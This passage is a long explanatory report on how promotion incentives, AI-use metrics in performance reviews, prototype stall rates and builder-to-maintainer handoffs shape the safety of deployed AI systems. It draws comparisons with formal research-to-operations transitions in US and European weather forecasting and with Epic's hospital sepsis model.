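Respondents took easy precautions more often than demanding ones. Forty-seven per cent had considered and protected data privacy, while 25 per cent had audited a generative AI tool and 14 per cent had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Smith and colleagues then examined how workplace conditions related to each precaution, allowing for industry and company size. Clear incentives were associated with more auditing, bias testing and adversarial testing, but had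 no statistically significant link with privacy protection or transparency efforts, which a manager can do alone. This pattern is consistent with people taking small precautions out of conscience but needing a reward, or at least permission, for anything that could delay a launch.

The survey cannot establish that the incentives caused the extra testing. The same people described both their workplace and their own behaviour, and a company careful enough to reward audits is probably careful in other ways. Commitment from leaders and written policies were also associated with greater use of every precaution. The odds that a respondent had done adversarial testing were about 14 times as high at companies with a policy on generative AI as at those without one.

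The interviews also suggest that a company can deploy a risky system without anyone deciding that the risk is worth taking, whether for a promotion or for any other reason. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed thought that product managers held the power. The product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed thought they were applying standards set by more senior people, and some at larger firms assumed that another team had already checked for problems. One trusted that colleagues had approved the tool.

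None of these studies links promotion data to later failures of AI systems. To do that, a researcher would need a company's promotion records, a list of who built what, and several years of incident reports, since some of the cascades that Sambasivan and colleagues describe took up to three years to appear. The researcher would also have to adjust for the difficulty of each system, because ambitious people may choose riskier projects. Large companies probably hold most of this information already. For now, the case that launch-based promotion makes AI less safe rests on economic theory and on what employees say about their own workplaces.

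### Reviews that count the use of AI

Since 2025, large employers have been making employees' use of AI in their own work a criterion in performance reviews. Microsoft asks staff to quantify their use, and Google has started to consider it in reviews, according to Built In. People Matters reported that Meta told employees AI use would not formally count until 2026, and eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* reports that the company has dashboards that track adoption by team. Accenture has warned senior staff that they will not be promoted unless they use AI, according to a February 2026 headline in Fortune's *performance reviews* coverage.

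These targets do not obviously favour builders. A maintainer who uses a coding agent to write tests can score as well as a builder who uses one to produce a demo. The risk is that employees spend time raising their scores and managers mistake the scores for good work.

Amazon's engineering leaders discussed this risk openly in a memo to staff, which the company published in October 2026 (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). They would prefer to judge engineers by long-term outcomes, but these arrive late and are hard to measure or separate from other trends. Amazon has therefore sometimes counted code changes, code reviews, use of AI tools, and tokens (the small units of text that a model processes and a company pays for). The leaders call such metrics "deeply flawed" and warn that turning them into targets could raise costs and make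 software more complex. Maintainers would have to deal with much of that complexity.

The leaders still defend the metrics, saying they correlate well with the results that matter. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) quotes part of their explanation, which is that people who are not adopting AI or raising their output metrics are falling behind. That is partly circular, because it uses one set of metrics to support another. Faster delivery is also a poor guide to deployment safety, since a team can ship more software and cause more outages at the same time.

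Tilo points out that the memo does not say whether Amazon uses these numbers in formal reviews or promotions, though it does describe them as appropriate, if used with care, when engineers think about their careers. The memo also includes a sensible safeguard for engineers who find that AI does not help with a task. They should document why and tell a manager, who should treat this as a finding rather than a failure.

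Employees have gamed some of the counts. An internal leaderboard at Amazon ranked employees by their activity on the company's AI coding platform, and some had agents do pointless tasks to climb it. Amazon shut the leaderboard down and said it had never been a formal or approved tool. Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) reports that a Meta employee built a similar ranking of more than 85,000 colleagues, and that the person at the top had used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days. It also reports a lawsuit in which 26 employees allege that Meta considered AI use when choosing whom to lay off, and that it kept counting while people were on sick or maternity leave. If Meta did consider AI use in layoffs, its employees had a much stronger reason to inflate their numbers than a place on a leaderboard.

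In *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026), the head of AI acceleration at the cybersecurity company Mimecast says that the company gives employees no credit for how much they use AI or how much time they save, and that bonuses depend partly on company-wide results. But managers also receive regular reports on each employee's AI use, and a manager who reads these every month may find them difficult to ignore at review time.

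The best evidence on the effects of such targets comes from outside the software industry. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. The rule got many people to try the assistant for the first time. But a suspicious number of employees stopped at almost exactly 200 queries, and 31 per cent of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

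The company later revised the scheme and cut the target to 100. Because branches made the change at different times, Gong and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that had not. Total queries fell by 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the fall. If the 31 per cent share still held just before the change, about 27 useless queries and only three useful ones disappeared from every 100. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7 per cent.

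The rise in sales suggests that the higher target had been taking effort away from the job itself, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts when tasks compete for effort, although the company also changed other parts of the scheme. Sales are easy to count, so the company could discover the harm its target had done. An engineering team that met a similar target by testing less might not discover the harm until its system failed.

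## How many prototypes reach production and what is lost on the way

An AI system can harm users only if it goes into use, and a large share of prototypes never do. That share is hard to estimate. Journalists, consultants and researchers have quoted failure rates of 53, 80, 85, 87, 90 and 95 per cent, but few of these figures measure what people use them to show.

### Where the failure rates come from

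The 87 per cent figure comes from a VentureBeat (2019) article about a conference panel on why companies struggle with AI. The writer mentioned in passing that only 13 per cent of data science projects reach production, and did not say where the number came from.

The advisory company Gartner (2020) also gave no method when it announced that 53 per cent of AI projects go from prototype to production. Nahar and colleagues, in the introduction to an otherwise careful study, mistakenly cite this figure as the share that fail. In 2021 a Gartner analyst put the success rate at about half and the average time from pilot to production at nine months, according to Campus Technology's *Gartner* (2021).

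Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that the 85 per cent figure began as a 2018 Gartner forecast that 85 per cent of AI projects through 2022 would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. A project usually has to be running before it can deliver an erroneous outcome, so the forecast was closer to a warning about bad launches than a count of abandoned projects.

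In 2024 the research institute RAND interviewed 65 AI experts about why AI projects fail. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* correctly reports that the 80 per cent failure rate often credited to RAND is an upper estimate from other research that RAND cited.

The most famous number, and the most recent, comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from a project at the MIT Media Lab, which opened by stating that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), investors treated this as an indictment of AI as a whole, which the research did not support. Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, tried to work out where the number came from and could not. MIT NANDA had interviewed 52 executives and collected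 153 survey responses at conferences, and it looked at results about six months after a pilot.

According to a separate finding in the same report, 60 per cent of organisations had evaluated tools made for a particular business task, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had one in production. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot reached production, and most of the 95 per cent without a tool in production had never run a pilot. About 40 per cent had deployed general chatbots. All of these percentages are shaky, since 5 per cent of 153 responses would be about eight organisations. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, who called on the project to release its data or retract the report.

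### Better surveys, with different things in the denominator

CIO Dive (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people in North America and Europe by the research company S&P Global, in which the average organisation had scrapped 46 per cent of its AI proofs of concept before production. The share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI initiatives rose from 17 to 42 per cent in a year. S&P Global (2025) also found that, among organisations investing in AI, the share using generative AI throughout the organisation had risen from 13 to 27 per cent, and the share using it in particular departments or projects from 28 to 33 per cent. Abandonment and deployment would both rise if companies were trying many more AI projects.

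*State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the consultancy ISG, counted use cases instead of companies. It reports that 31 per cent of the use cases studied had reached full production, double the share in 2024. Companies had already prioritised the use cases in the study, and some of the remaining 69 per cent may simply have been unfinished.

The largest of the recent surveys is Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Deloitte, which sells AI services, questioned 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, according to the summary *Deloitte State of AI Enterprise 2026* (2026). A quarter of the leaders said their organisation had moved at least 40 per cent of its AI experiments into production. The question began "In your estimation", according to another Deloitte report, *State of AI in energy, resources and industrials industry*, so the answers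 are estimates by people directly involved in the projects they were judging.

Journalists have since misreported this result in two ways. The News International ran the headline *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026), and TechCentral.ie reported that a quarter of respondents had moved half or more of their trials into production. Deloitte's answers are consistent with a wide range of average deployment rates. If a quarter of organisations deployed exactly 40 per cent of their experiments and the rest deployed none, the average would be 10 per cent. If that quarter deployed everything and the rest deployed just under 40 per cent, it would be almost 55 per cent.

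Much of the disagreement between surveys would remain even if everyone answered accurately. A company might consider 40 ideas for using AI, build 20 prototypes, pilot eight of them with real staff and launch four. Its success rate would be 10 per cent of ideas, 20 per cent of prototypes or 50 per cent of pilots. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) describes a survey in which "over half of firms" had abandoned AI projects. The same company would count among them if unclear goals had led it to drop even one of the 16 prototypes it didn't launch.

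Roughly half of AI prototypes probably stall, and quite possibly more, but nobody knows the figure to within 20 percentage points.

### What a high stall rate can tell us

Even that rough figure is evidence that organisations do not routinely push demos into use. If an impressive demo were enough to get a system launched, far more prototypes would survive. Caution stops some of them: the obstacles companies named most often to S&P Global were cost, data privacy and security risks, and at least the last two are reasons a careful company would give for not launching.

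However, many prototypes stall for reasons unrelated to risk. From 2019 to 2023, three Stanford researchers observed software developers at a multinational fashion company. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) compares two of those developers' projects. The successful one was a tool for distributing products to shops. About ten specialists did that job, all in much the same way and for the same boss, and they gladly explained it because the tool would help them. The later project was meant to improve the ratio of sales to payroll costs in shops. The developers needed to learn from nearly 200 store managers, who answered to different people, ran very different shops and did not consider the ratio central to their work. The project failed because the developers could not get the knowledge they needed to make it useful, not because anyone had judged it dangerous.

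A stall rate is therefore no guide to the safety of the systems that do launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 prototypes, 30 of which have a serious hidden fault, and launches 20, a stall rate of 80 per cent. With the same stall rate, the number of faulty systems launched depends on how the company chooses the 20. If it chooses without regard to the faults, it will launch about six faulty systems. If a thorough review removes most of the faulty prototypes first, it might launch one or two. If executives choose the most polished demos, and the builders made time for the polish by skipping tests, it might launch ten.

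A high stall rate can be a sign of good engineering. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) call the complaint that 90 per cent of models never reach production "misguided" in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, the first account of their interviews with engineers. Engineers try out many versions of a model and expect to ship only the best. A team that trains 50 versions and deploys one has discarded 98 per cent of its models, which may be the right decision. One engineer said that releasing a change in stages could take several months, so it was worth discarding weak ideas early. But the engineers were mostly looking for gains in performance, and a version can perform best overall while failing badly on some rare kind of input.

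Nahar and colleagues found some direct evidence of rushed launches. Three of their interviewees, each at a different organisation, said their teams had deployed substandard models when they ran out of time. Another said deployments had been late or had not happened. Four accounts are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the same pressure can lead to a bad launch in one organisation and no launch in another.

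None of the surveys tracked systems after launch, so this project would have counted as a success in all of them. On the VentureBeat panel, Chris Chapo, then head of data and analytics at the clothing retailer Gap, described an early project to predict which sizes the company would need. The data scientists gave their algorithm to an engineer, who rewrote it in another programming language and put it into use. Four years later, the company realised that the system had been broken for three and a half years because, Chapo said, "nobody owned it."

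### Who looks after a model once it is running

Gap's system went through the kind of handoff that critics have in mind. Nahar and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how common such handoffs are, because they mapped who was responsible for what in each of the 28 organisations they studied.

| Arrangement | Organisations | What passes between teams |
|---|---|---|
| The model team deploys and runs its own model | 18 | The model's predictions |
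| One team handles both the model and the product | 5 | Nothing, until somebody leaves |
| The model team gives its code or model files to the product team | 4 | The model and the duty to run it |
| A separate team handles deployment | 1 | The model and the work of deploying it |

A clean transfer to other people therefore happened in at most five of the 28 organisations. At two of the four organisations in the third row, interviewees said they had to rewrite the data scientists' code, much as Gap's engineer did.

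The 18 organisations in the first row had not necessarily solved the problem, because deploying a model takes different skills from training one. Five of their model teams were mostly data scientists with little engineering experience, seven were mostly software engineers who had picked up some data science, and six were a mixture. The teams also didn't always know the people who used their model. One manufacturer had outsourced its quality-control model to four data scientists at another company. The manufacturer is in the first row because the data scientists deployed the model themselves, but their relationship with the people at the manufacturer was formal and rather distant.

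Some builders who remain responsible for a system don't want that responsibility either. A data scientist on a combined team had struggled to persuade the team lead to hire an engineer for deployment work, and said, "I just didn't want this to be my main responsibility." Requiring builders to maintain their systems makes them deal with the consequences of their decisions, but doesn't give them the time or skill to do the maintenance well.

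The researchers found clean transfers far less often than work that nobody was responsible for, such as testing the whole system or collecting telemetry, which 17 of the organisations did not do. At five organisations, people said testing had gone to an existing quality-assurance department, which had no experience with machine learning.

Where telemetry existed, it belonged to the product or operations team, and the model team could not always see it. Four interviewees said they depended on the product team to tell them about problems. Others complained that product and operations staff did not know enough data science to give useful feedback. A model team in that position may be fully responsible for its model and not know that it is failing. One eight-person team that built a health product for a government client heard from the client only when something went wrong.

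These findings change the second of the four claims, that the handoff passes risk to people who did not choose to launch. The complaint about builders and maintainers assumes that somebody has the maintainer's job. In much of this sample, nobody was responsible for an important part of that job, so the risk could pass only to the users.

The sample included few of the people most likely to inherit a system. Only two of the 45 interviewees worked in operations, while 23 had jobs focused on machine learning. At several organisations the researchers spoke to only one person. Most interviewees were recruited outside the largest technology companies, where telemetry was most common and responsibilities were usually clearer. But all ten interviewees who commented on a draft of the paper broadly agreed with it.

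### What engineers do when a model gets worse

Interviews with 18 engineers by Shankar and colleagues show, by contrast, what maintenance can look like when someone is responsible for it. Each engineer was responsible for developing, deploying, retraining and monitoring models. They came in equal numbers from small, medium and large companies, and worked on products in areas such as self-driving cars, banking and advertising.

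At many of these companies, engineers take turns being on call. When a model starts making bad predictions, the quickest fix is to replace it. Six of the engineers described switching to an older version, a simpler model or one they had retrained. A team can do this only if it has kept its old models and recorded every change.

Going back to an older version works well if the latest release caused the problem. It's less likely to help if the world has changed, because the older model was trained on even older data. At the invented insurer, every earlier version of the claims sorter would have been just as likely to flag the new invoices. The engineers usually dealt with drift by retraining on fresh data, which they preferred to more sophisticated methods meant to make a model robust to change.

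Retraining takes time, and it helps to know what went wrong, so engineers split the predictions into groups, for example by type of customer or document, until they find where the errors are. They may then patch those cases with a rule, like the one for the Egyptian president's name, or block outputs that are obviously wrong.

In the final step, engineers add the failed cases to their test data. Later versions must then pass those cases before going into production, so the team doesn't have to discover the same fault twice. This step takes a lot of effort, and it is easy to skip because the system already works again. Many teams kept several such test sets and updated them regularly, with particular attention to groups of users whose results an overall average might hide.

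Shankar and colleagues describe a tension engineers face between fixing a system fast and documenting the fix, which leaves teams relying on "tribal knowledge", things people know but have never written down. Some of the necessary work was not in the company's plans. One engineer fixed small things for other teams to build up goodwill and be able to ask for their help later, but did not enjoy doing it.

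### What changes when the prototype is an agent

Pan and colleagues asked similar questions about AI agents between April and November 2025. They interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and six in pilots with real users. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot.

Agents lose much of their freedom on the way to production. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one agent could explore freely, but it worked in an isolated environment and its work had to pass strict automated checks before reaching production. Deployed agents also took fewer steps between human interventions than research prototypes did. One agent that investigates faults in a company's systems can read data but not change anything, so it writes a bug report and an engineer makes the repair.

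Many teams also begin with users who can tolerate mistakes. Of the surveyed agents, 52 per cent mainly served the organisation's own employees, and interviewees said they released agents internally first because errors did less harm there and experts were nearby to spot them. This is strong evidence that builders do not simply release demos to the public. These developers understood that what worked in a demo would not be reliable enough, and they deliberately gave up some of its abilities.

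Their testing was less impressive. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. Some had good reasons, because regulated fields may have no public data and getting experts to write test cases can take months. But a team that learns mainly from production discovers some faults only after they have affected someone. It also has no test cases to give to whoever takes over.

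Security got less attention than correctness. Teams mostly tried to keep agents secure by restricting what they could do, for instance by not allowing them to write to a database. Reading can be risky too, and 69 per cent of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

Agents also depend on the people who built the underlying model, whom the maintainer has probably never met. Seventeen of the 20 teams used proprietary models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Agent developers write instructions and tests around the behavior of a particular model, so switching to a newer, more capable one can break an agent that used to work. One team had to keep old models running alongside their replacements for this reason. Even excellent notes from the people who built the agent may not prepare its maintainer for a change that another company makes to the model.

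Pan and colleagues found many of these systems through their own professional networks and warn against treating their percentages as estimates of how common a practice is. Teams may also have relaxed their step limits since November 2025 as the models improved.

### What a handoff loses

When a system does change hands, the code usually arrives intact, but knowledge that its maintainer will need is often lost. There are at least four kinds of such knowledge, and the insurer's claims sorter can illustrate each, with invented details.

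**Assumptions about the data.** Suppose the data scientists knew that a blank in the "previous claims" column meant that nobody had looked up the customer's history, so they trained the model to treat a blank as unknown. A year after the handoff, another department tidies the database and replaces all the blanks with zeros. The model now treats thousands of customers with unknown histories as people who have never made a claim, and it pays some claims that it should have sent to an adjuster. No error appears, because zero is a valid number.

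The interviews by Nahar and colleagues suggest that this example is fairly ordinary. Written descriptions of data were almost never good enough for the people building models, who kept the missing details in their heads. One engineer worked with data that could have 10,000 columns and said it was impossible to track them all. Several interviewees said that data sources had changed without warning. In another case, the model team and the product team discovered only late in the project, after a lot of back and forth, that they had different ideas about what the model's input should look like. Such misunderstandings can start a data cascade even when each team's own work is sound.

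**Known failures.** During testing, the two data scientists noticed that the sorter could not read handwritten invoices, so they gave those claims to an adjuster instead. They meant to mention this, but the engineers who connected the sorter to the payment system never heard about it and sent every claim through the model. If 2 per cent of the 4,000 daily claims include a handwritten invoice, the sorter now makes unreliable decisions on 80 claims a day.

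A known failure can come back after somebody has fixed it. If the fix is a line in the code and no test checks for the problem, a maintainer who retrains the model or cleans up the code may undo the fix without noticing. The engineers in the Shankar interviews turned failures into test cases, which can catch a returning failure even after the person who wrote the test has left, whereas a warning in conversation depends on both people remembering it.

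**Test conditions.** Everyone involved will probably hear that the sorter matched 96 per cent of the adjusters' old decisions, because that figure is easy to put on a slide. They are much less likely to hear that all the test claims had complete paperwork. The operations team therefore plans for the sorter to be wrong on 4 per cent of claims, or 160 a day. If half of real claims arrive incomplete and the sorter is wrong on 20 per cent of those, it will make 80 errors a day on complete claims and 400 on incomplete ones, three times what the team planned for. The adjusters who are supposed to catch the errors then fall behind, and some start approving the sorter's decisions without reading the claims.

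Sometimes the builders lack this knowledge themselves. Many of the model teams that Nahar and colleagues studied did not know what production data would look like, so they could not tell whether their tests resembled it. Interviewees at four organisations also said that other teams trusted a model less, and hesitated to adopt it, when they could not see how the model team had tested it. Those teams were right to hesitate, and some prototypes counted as failures in surveys may have stalled for this reason.

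**Reasons for choices.** The data scientists set the sorter to refer a claim to the fraud team only when the model was at least 90 per cent confident, because the team could investigate just 50 claims a day. A new maintainer finds the number 0.9 in the code with no explanation. Lowering it to 0.8 seems likely to catch more fraud, and in a test on old claims it does. In production, the lower threshold sends the team 150 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 100 claims every day, and most of the people waiting may be honest.

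A more cautious maintainer would leave the number alone. But if the fraud team later doubles in size, the setting will be too strict, and fraudulent claims that the team now has time to investigate will go through. Without knowing why the number was chosen, the maintainer cannot tell whether it was a careful decision or an arbitrary one, and can only guess whether to change it.

All four losses can also happen when builders resign. Two people at a startup told Nahar and colleagues that, because of poor documentation, they had lost knowledge when coworkers left, and occasionally even the model itself. A team that keeps its own models for years is less likely to suffer from a badly planned transfer, but it may feel less need to write anything down.

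Better records would prevent many of these failures, especially if the old and new teams also ran the system together for a while, as weather services do with new forecasting models. Better records would have helped Gap less. The engineer there had the algorithm and understood it well enough to rewrite it. Even if the company had also given that engineer a complete account of the data, the tests and the reasons for every setting, nobody would have had a reason to open it, because for three and a half years nobody had the job of checking whether the predicted sizes were right.

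## Formal handoffs in weather forecasting and hospitals

US weather forecasting in the 1990s had a problem much like Gap's. The National Research Council's *From Research to Operations in Weather Satellites and Numerical Weather Prediction* (2000) is subtitled *Crossing the Valley of Death*, a common name for the stage where good research fails to reach practical use. Weather services call the move from research to production "research to operations".

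The Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the Environmental Modeling Center, the part of the National Weather Service that develops and maintains its forecast models. Outside the military, it was clear who was responsible for weather research and who was responsible for forecasting, but not who was responsible for moving research into forecasting, even within the Center. The Center also lacked the computing power to run a new model alongside the one in use, and its base budget provided only 47 per cent of its staff funding. The rest was temporary money from funders whose aims could differ from the Center's.

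Useful work arrived late as a result. More than a decade passed between the first weather satellite and the routine use of satellite data in forecasting, and it took another five years for the data to reach operational forecast models. The insurer's claims sorter launched too soon, but some of the Council's remedies would have helped there too, including a proper test facility, secure funding for essential staff and a named owner for the transfer.

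### The steps from research to operations

The Weather Service is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The order *NAO 216-105B* (2016) sets out NOAA's current approach and covers all the research the agency funds. It borrows an idea from NASA and sorts projects into nine readiness levels. A project reaches a level only when it has met all of that level's requirements.

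| Levels | What the project has achieved |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Basic research, then research with a practical aim |
| 3–5 | A proof of concept, then successful tests in a laboratory and in a more relevant environment |
| 6–7 | A prototype demonstrated in a test environment, then in near-real conditions |
| 8 | A finished system that works in the user's environment, with training and documentation complete and the operator's or user's approval |
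| 9 | Routine use |

The claims sorter had reached about level 4 when the operating officer set a launch date. It then went to level 9 within a quarter, and nobody asked the maintainer for the approval that level 8 requires.

For projects going beyond level 4, NOAA recommends a transition plan, a written agreement between the researchers and the people who will receive the system. The plan sets acceptance criteria, estimates the cost of the transfer and identifies who will pay. Where necessary, it also covers the cost of later operation, staff training and keeping the old system running during the change. The heads of the NOAA offices involved, or their deputies, approve the plan and decide whether a project needs a written one, so a risky project can go without a plan if they misjudge it.

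Researchers and forecasters try out new tools together in testbeds, which imitate working conditions without putting the public forecast at risk. Under NOAA's *Best Practices for a 3 Phase Framework of Transition Plans Version 2.0* (2024), the Weather Service becomes more involved as a project matures. According to NOAA's guidance for its plan template, the receiving office makes the final decision, and signing a plan neither binds anyone nor guarantees funding. The office can therefore refuse a system that the researchers consider finished, or want one but lack the money to run it. The research side provides some of the money for getting research ready. *A New Program to Support Transitioning Weather Research to Operations* (Cortinas, 2016) describes a $3 million fund that NOAA's research office distributed competitively in 2015, partly according to operational need.

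NOAA's *HREFv3 Official Evaluation* (2020) gives the schedule for the last few steps of one upgrade, to a system that combines several detailed forecasts. The new version began a parallel run in April 2020, making forecasts from live data while the old version continued to supply the official ones. Forecasters around the country evaluated it and had until 7 August to send recommendations. The director's office of the national forecasting centres approved it on 28 August. The developers were scheduled to hand the code to the operations staff two weeks later, with a technical test in January and a launch in February. According to NOAA's list of changes, the new version launched on 11 May 2021, 13 months after the parallel run began.

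### A launch that stopped after approval

The developers of version 15 of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US global model, started a parallel run in April 2018 and also tested the model on three years of past weather. *GDAS/GFS V15.0.0 Upgrades for Q2FY2019* (Yang, 2018), the project lead's presentation to managers, reported better rain forecasts and storm tracks but also listed faults, including forecasts that were too cold in Alaska and worse track forecasts for Atlantic hurricanes, which the National Hurricane Center had reported. The presentation concluded, "We believe the benefits greatly overweigh the concerns." The director's office approved the plan in October, but the approval did not settle whether the model would go into operation.

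Gross (2019) explains in *Status update on GFSv15 (FV3-based GFS)* that in July developers had changed how the model handled snow, because snow was not melting properly in warm conditions. In September they had corrected an error in the angle of the sun. That winter, the first change caused too much snow to pile up when temperatures were near freezing, and the second made an existing cold bias worse. The Weather Service paused the launch on 26 February 2019.

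The developers made three more changes, which reduced both problems without removing them. According to *Upgrade to the GFS to V15.1* (Gross, 2019), the pause followed concerns from the weather community, and the Service lifted it in May after deciding that the new version was better overall. The model launched on 12 June. The Service planned to keep the previous version running until the end of September, so forecasters could still compare the two.

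People outside the development team were able to delay this launch only because they had somewhere to complain. *The Model Evaluation Group (MEG) at The Environmental Modeling Center* (Manikin, Bentley and colleagues, 2020) describes a group that began with two people in 2012 and now acts as a go-between for modellers and forecasters. The group looks at individual weather maps as well as average scores. Early in the GFS evaluation, a forecaster noticed that the model was predicting storms over coastal waters where there should have been none. The group traced them to faulty sea temperatures and alerted the developers, who fixed the fault.

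In the same presentation that asked for approval, Yang complained that testing every upgrade on more than three years of past weather was becoming unsustainable and delaying improvements. The developers had used 11 sets of runs covering about 2,000 days. They argued that faster upgrades would let them fix faults sooner, which is reasonable if a fault is minor and the old model has worse ones. But the winter problem appeared after they had asked for approval, so a faster process could have put it into the official forecast.

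### AI models go through the same door

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) serves 35 countries and has long run the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), one of the world's leading models that calculate the weather from the laws of physics. ECMWF's newer Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) instead learns from decades of past weather how conditions usually develop.

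ECMWF's archive of AIFS forecasts begins in February 2024, a year before the model became operational on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) describes the model as experimental for some months of that year, while the centre improved it with help from users. With the launch, ECMWF committed to supporting the model 24 hours a day. AIFS beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, and used roughly a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

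Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan report in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that the model forecast a January 2025 snowfall on the US Gulf Coast four days ahead, although such snow falls there only about once a century. Earlier versions had produced too much light rain. The developers reduced this by adding limits that rule out impossible results, such as negative rainfall. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports substantially better rain forecasts. But the operational model still struggled with small, extreme events.

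That weakness arises partly because developers trained AIFS Single to minimise the average squared error, which rewards cautious forecasts. Suppose a storm with winds of 60 knots is equally likely to hit town A or town B, and the other town will be calm. A forecast of 60 knots at A and none at B has a squared error of zero if it is right and 7,200 if it is wrong (60² at each town), an average of 3,600. A forecast of 30 knots at both towns always has an error of 1,800. The second forecast has half the average error, even though it doesn't predict 60-knot winds at either town.

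On 1 July 2025, ECMWF launched a second version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather. The ECMWF Newsletter's *ECMWF's ensemble AI forecasts became operational this month* (2025) again reports gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures, although the new version runs at a lower resolution than the physics-based forecasts.

Both versions run beside IFS and could not simply replace it, because AIFS takes its starting conditions from IFS, which produces them by combining an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations. A change to IFS can therefore affect AIFS. In 2026 ECMWF announced upgrades to both systems, and its technical notes compare the new AI ensemble's forecasts for January to March when started from the old and new versions of IFS. Teams building on another company's language model would like to run this kind of test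 before the model changes, but ECMWF can run it more easily because it maintains both systems.

NOAA moved faster. Its *Change Log* dates its public demonstrations of AI global models to May 2025, and three models became operational on 17 December. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes them. AIGFS makes a single forecast, using a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast model that NOAA trained further on its own and other data. It needs about 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of the ordinary GFS. AIGEFS makes 31 forecasts, and HGEFS combines these with 31 from the older physics-based ensemble.

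HGEFS, which combines the AI ensemble with the older physics-based one, beat both on all the major measures of the atmosphere, so NOAA had a practical reason to keep the older ensemble. AIGFS predicted the paths of tropical cyclones significantly better than GFS at five to six days, but it was somewhat worse at predicting their strength. HGEFS had the same weakness compared with the physics-based ensemble. NOAA launched the models anyway. This was probably a sensible risk while forecasters could still consult the older models, but it would have been a poor one if the AI models had replaced them.

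The published claims did not quite match. In October, Wang and colleagues called the AI ensemble's performance comparable to the physics-based one's. According to the launch announcement, reproduced in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the AI ensemble had improved performance that extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. The two statements may refer to different measures or versions. Outsiders could not easily check the claims on NOAA's main verification site, because the pages for these models did not appear until June 2026, six months after the launch, according to the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026).

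Shi (2026) reports later results in which AIGFS was significantly better than GFS at predicting large-scale pressure patterns and had a smaller temperature bias over the mainland United States. On 27 July 2026 NOAA upgraded AIGFS with a training method that no longer relied on squared error at each point. According to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), this and two other changes improved forecasts of cyclone strength and rain, and reduced blurring. The notice refers questions about data delivery to the operations staff and questions about the model to the centre that built it, so the builders were still answerable for their model seven months after launch.

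### Old models have to be maintained too

Running old and new models together gives forecasters something to fall back on, but leaves more systems to maintain. *RRFS/REFS Webinar* (Pyle, 2026) presents a new physics-based system for North America that should replace four others. Some of these had gone years without a major upgrade, and one had its last in October 2015. Pyle cites maintenance costs and technical debt as reasons for retiring them.

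Forecasters tested the new system in spring 2025 and complained that it made the air over western deserts too moist, which could hide a fire risk. It also showed the Great Salt Lake as too large. The launch was already delayed for other reasons, and the developers used the extra time to fix both faults. The system could still make thunderstorms too intense and predict too much heavy rain, and fixing this depends on a redesign that may arrive in 2028. NOAA had planned to retire two more models at the same time but dropped that plan in 2023, so it now has to keep them running without developing them.

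The RRFS launch date has moved from about April 2026 to 31 August and then to 6 October, the date given in the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS)* (2026). Weather can also delay the launch of a model that is ready. In March 2021 the Service delayed a GFS upgrade because of a "Critical Weather Day", according to its *Upgrade NCEP Global Forecast Systems (GFS) to v16* (2021).

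### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals often receive models built by outside companies. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, offered its customers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so a reliable warning would be valuable. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had published much about its accuracy.

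Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, about 7 per cent. For each stay, they compared the model's scores before any onset of sepsis with what happened to the patient.

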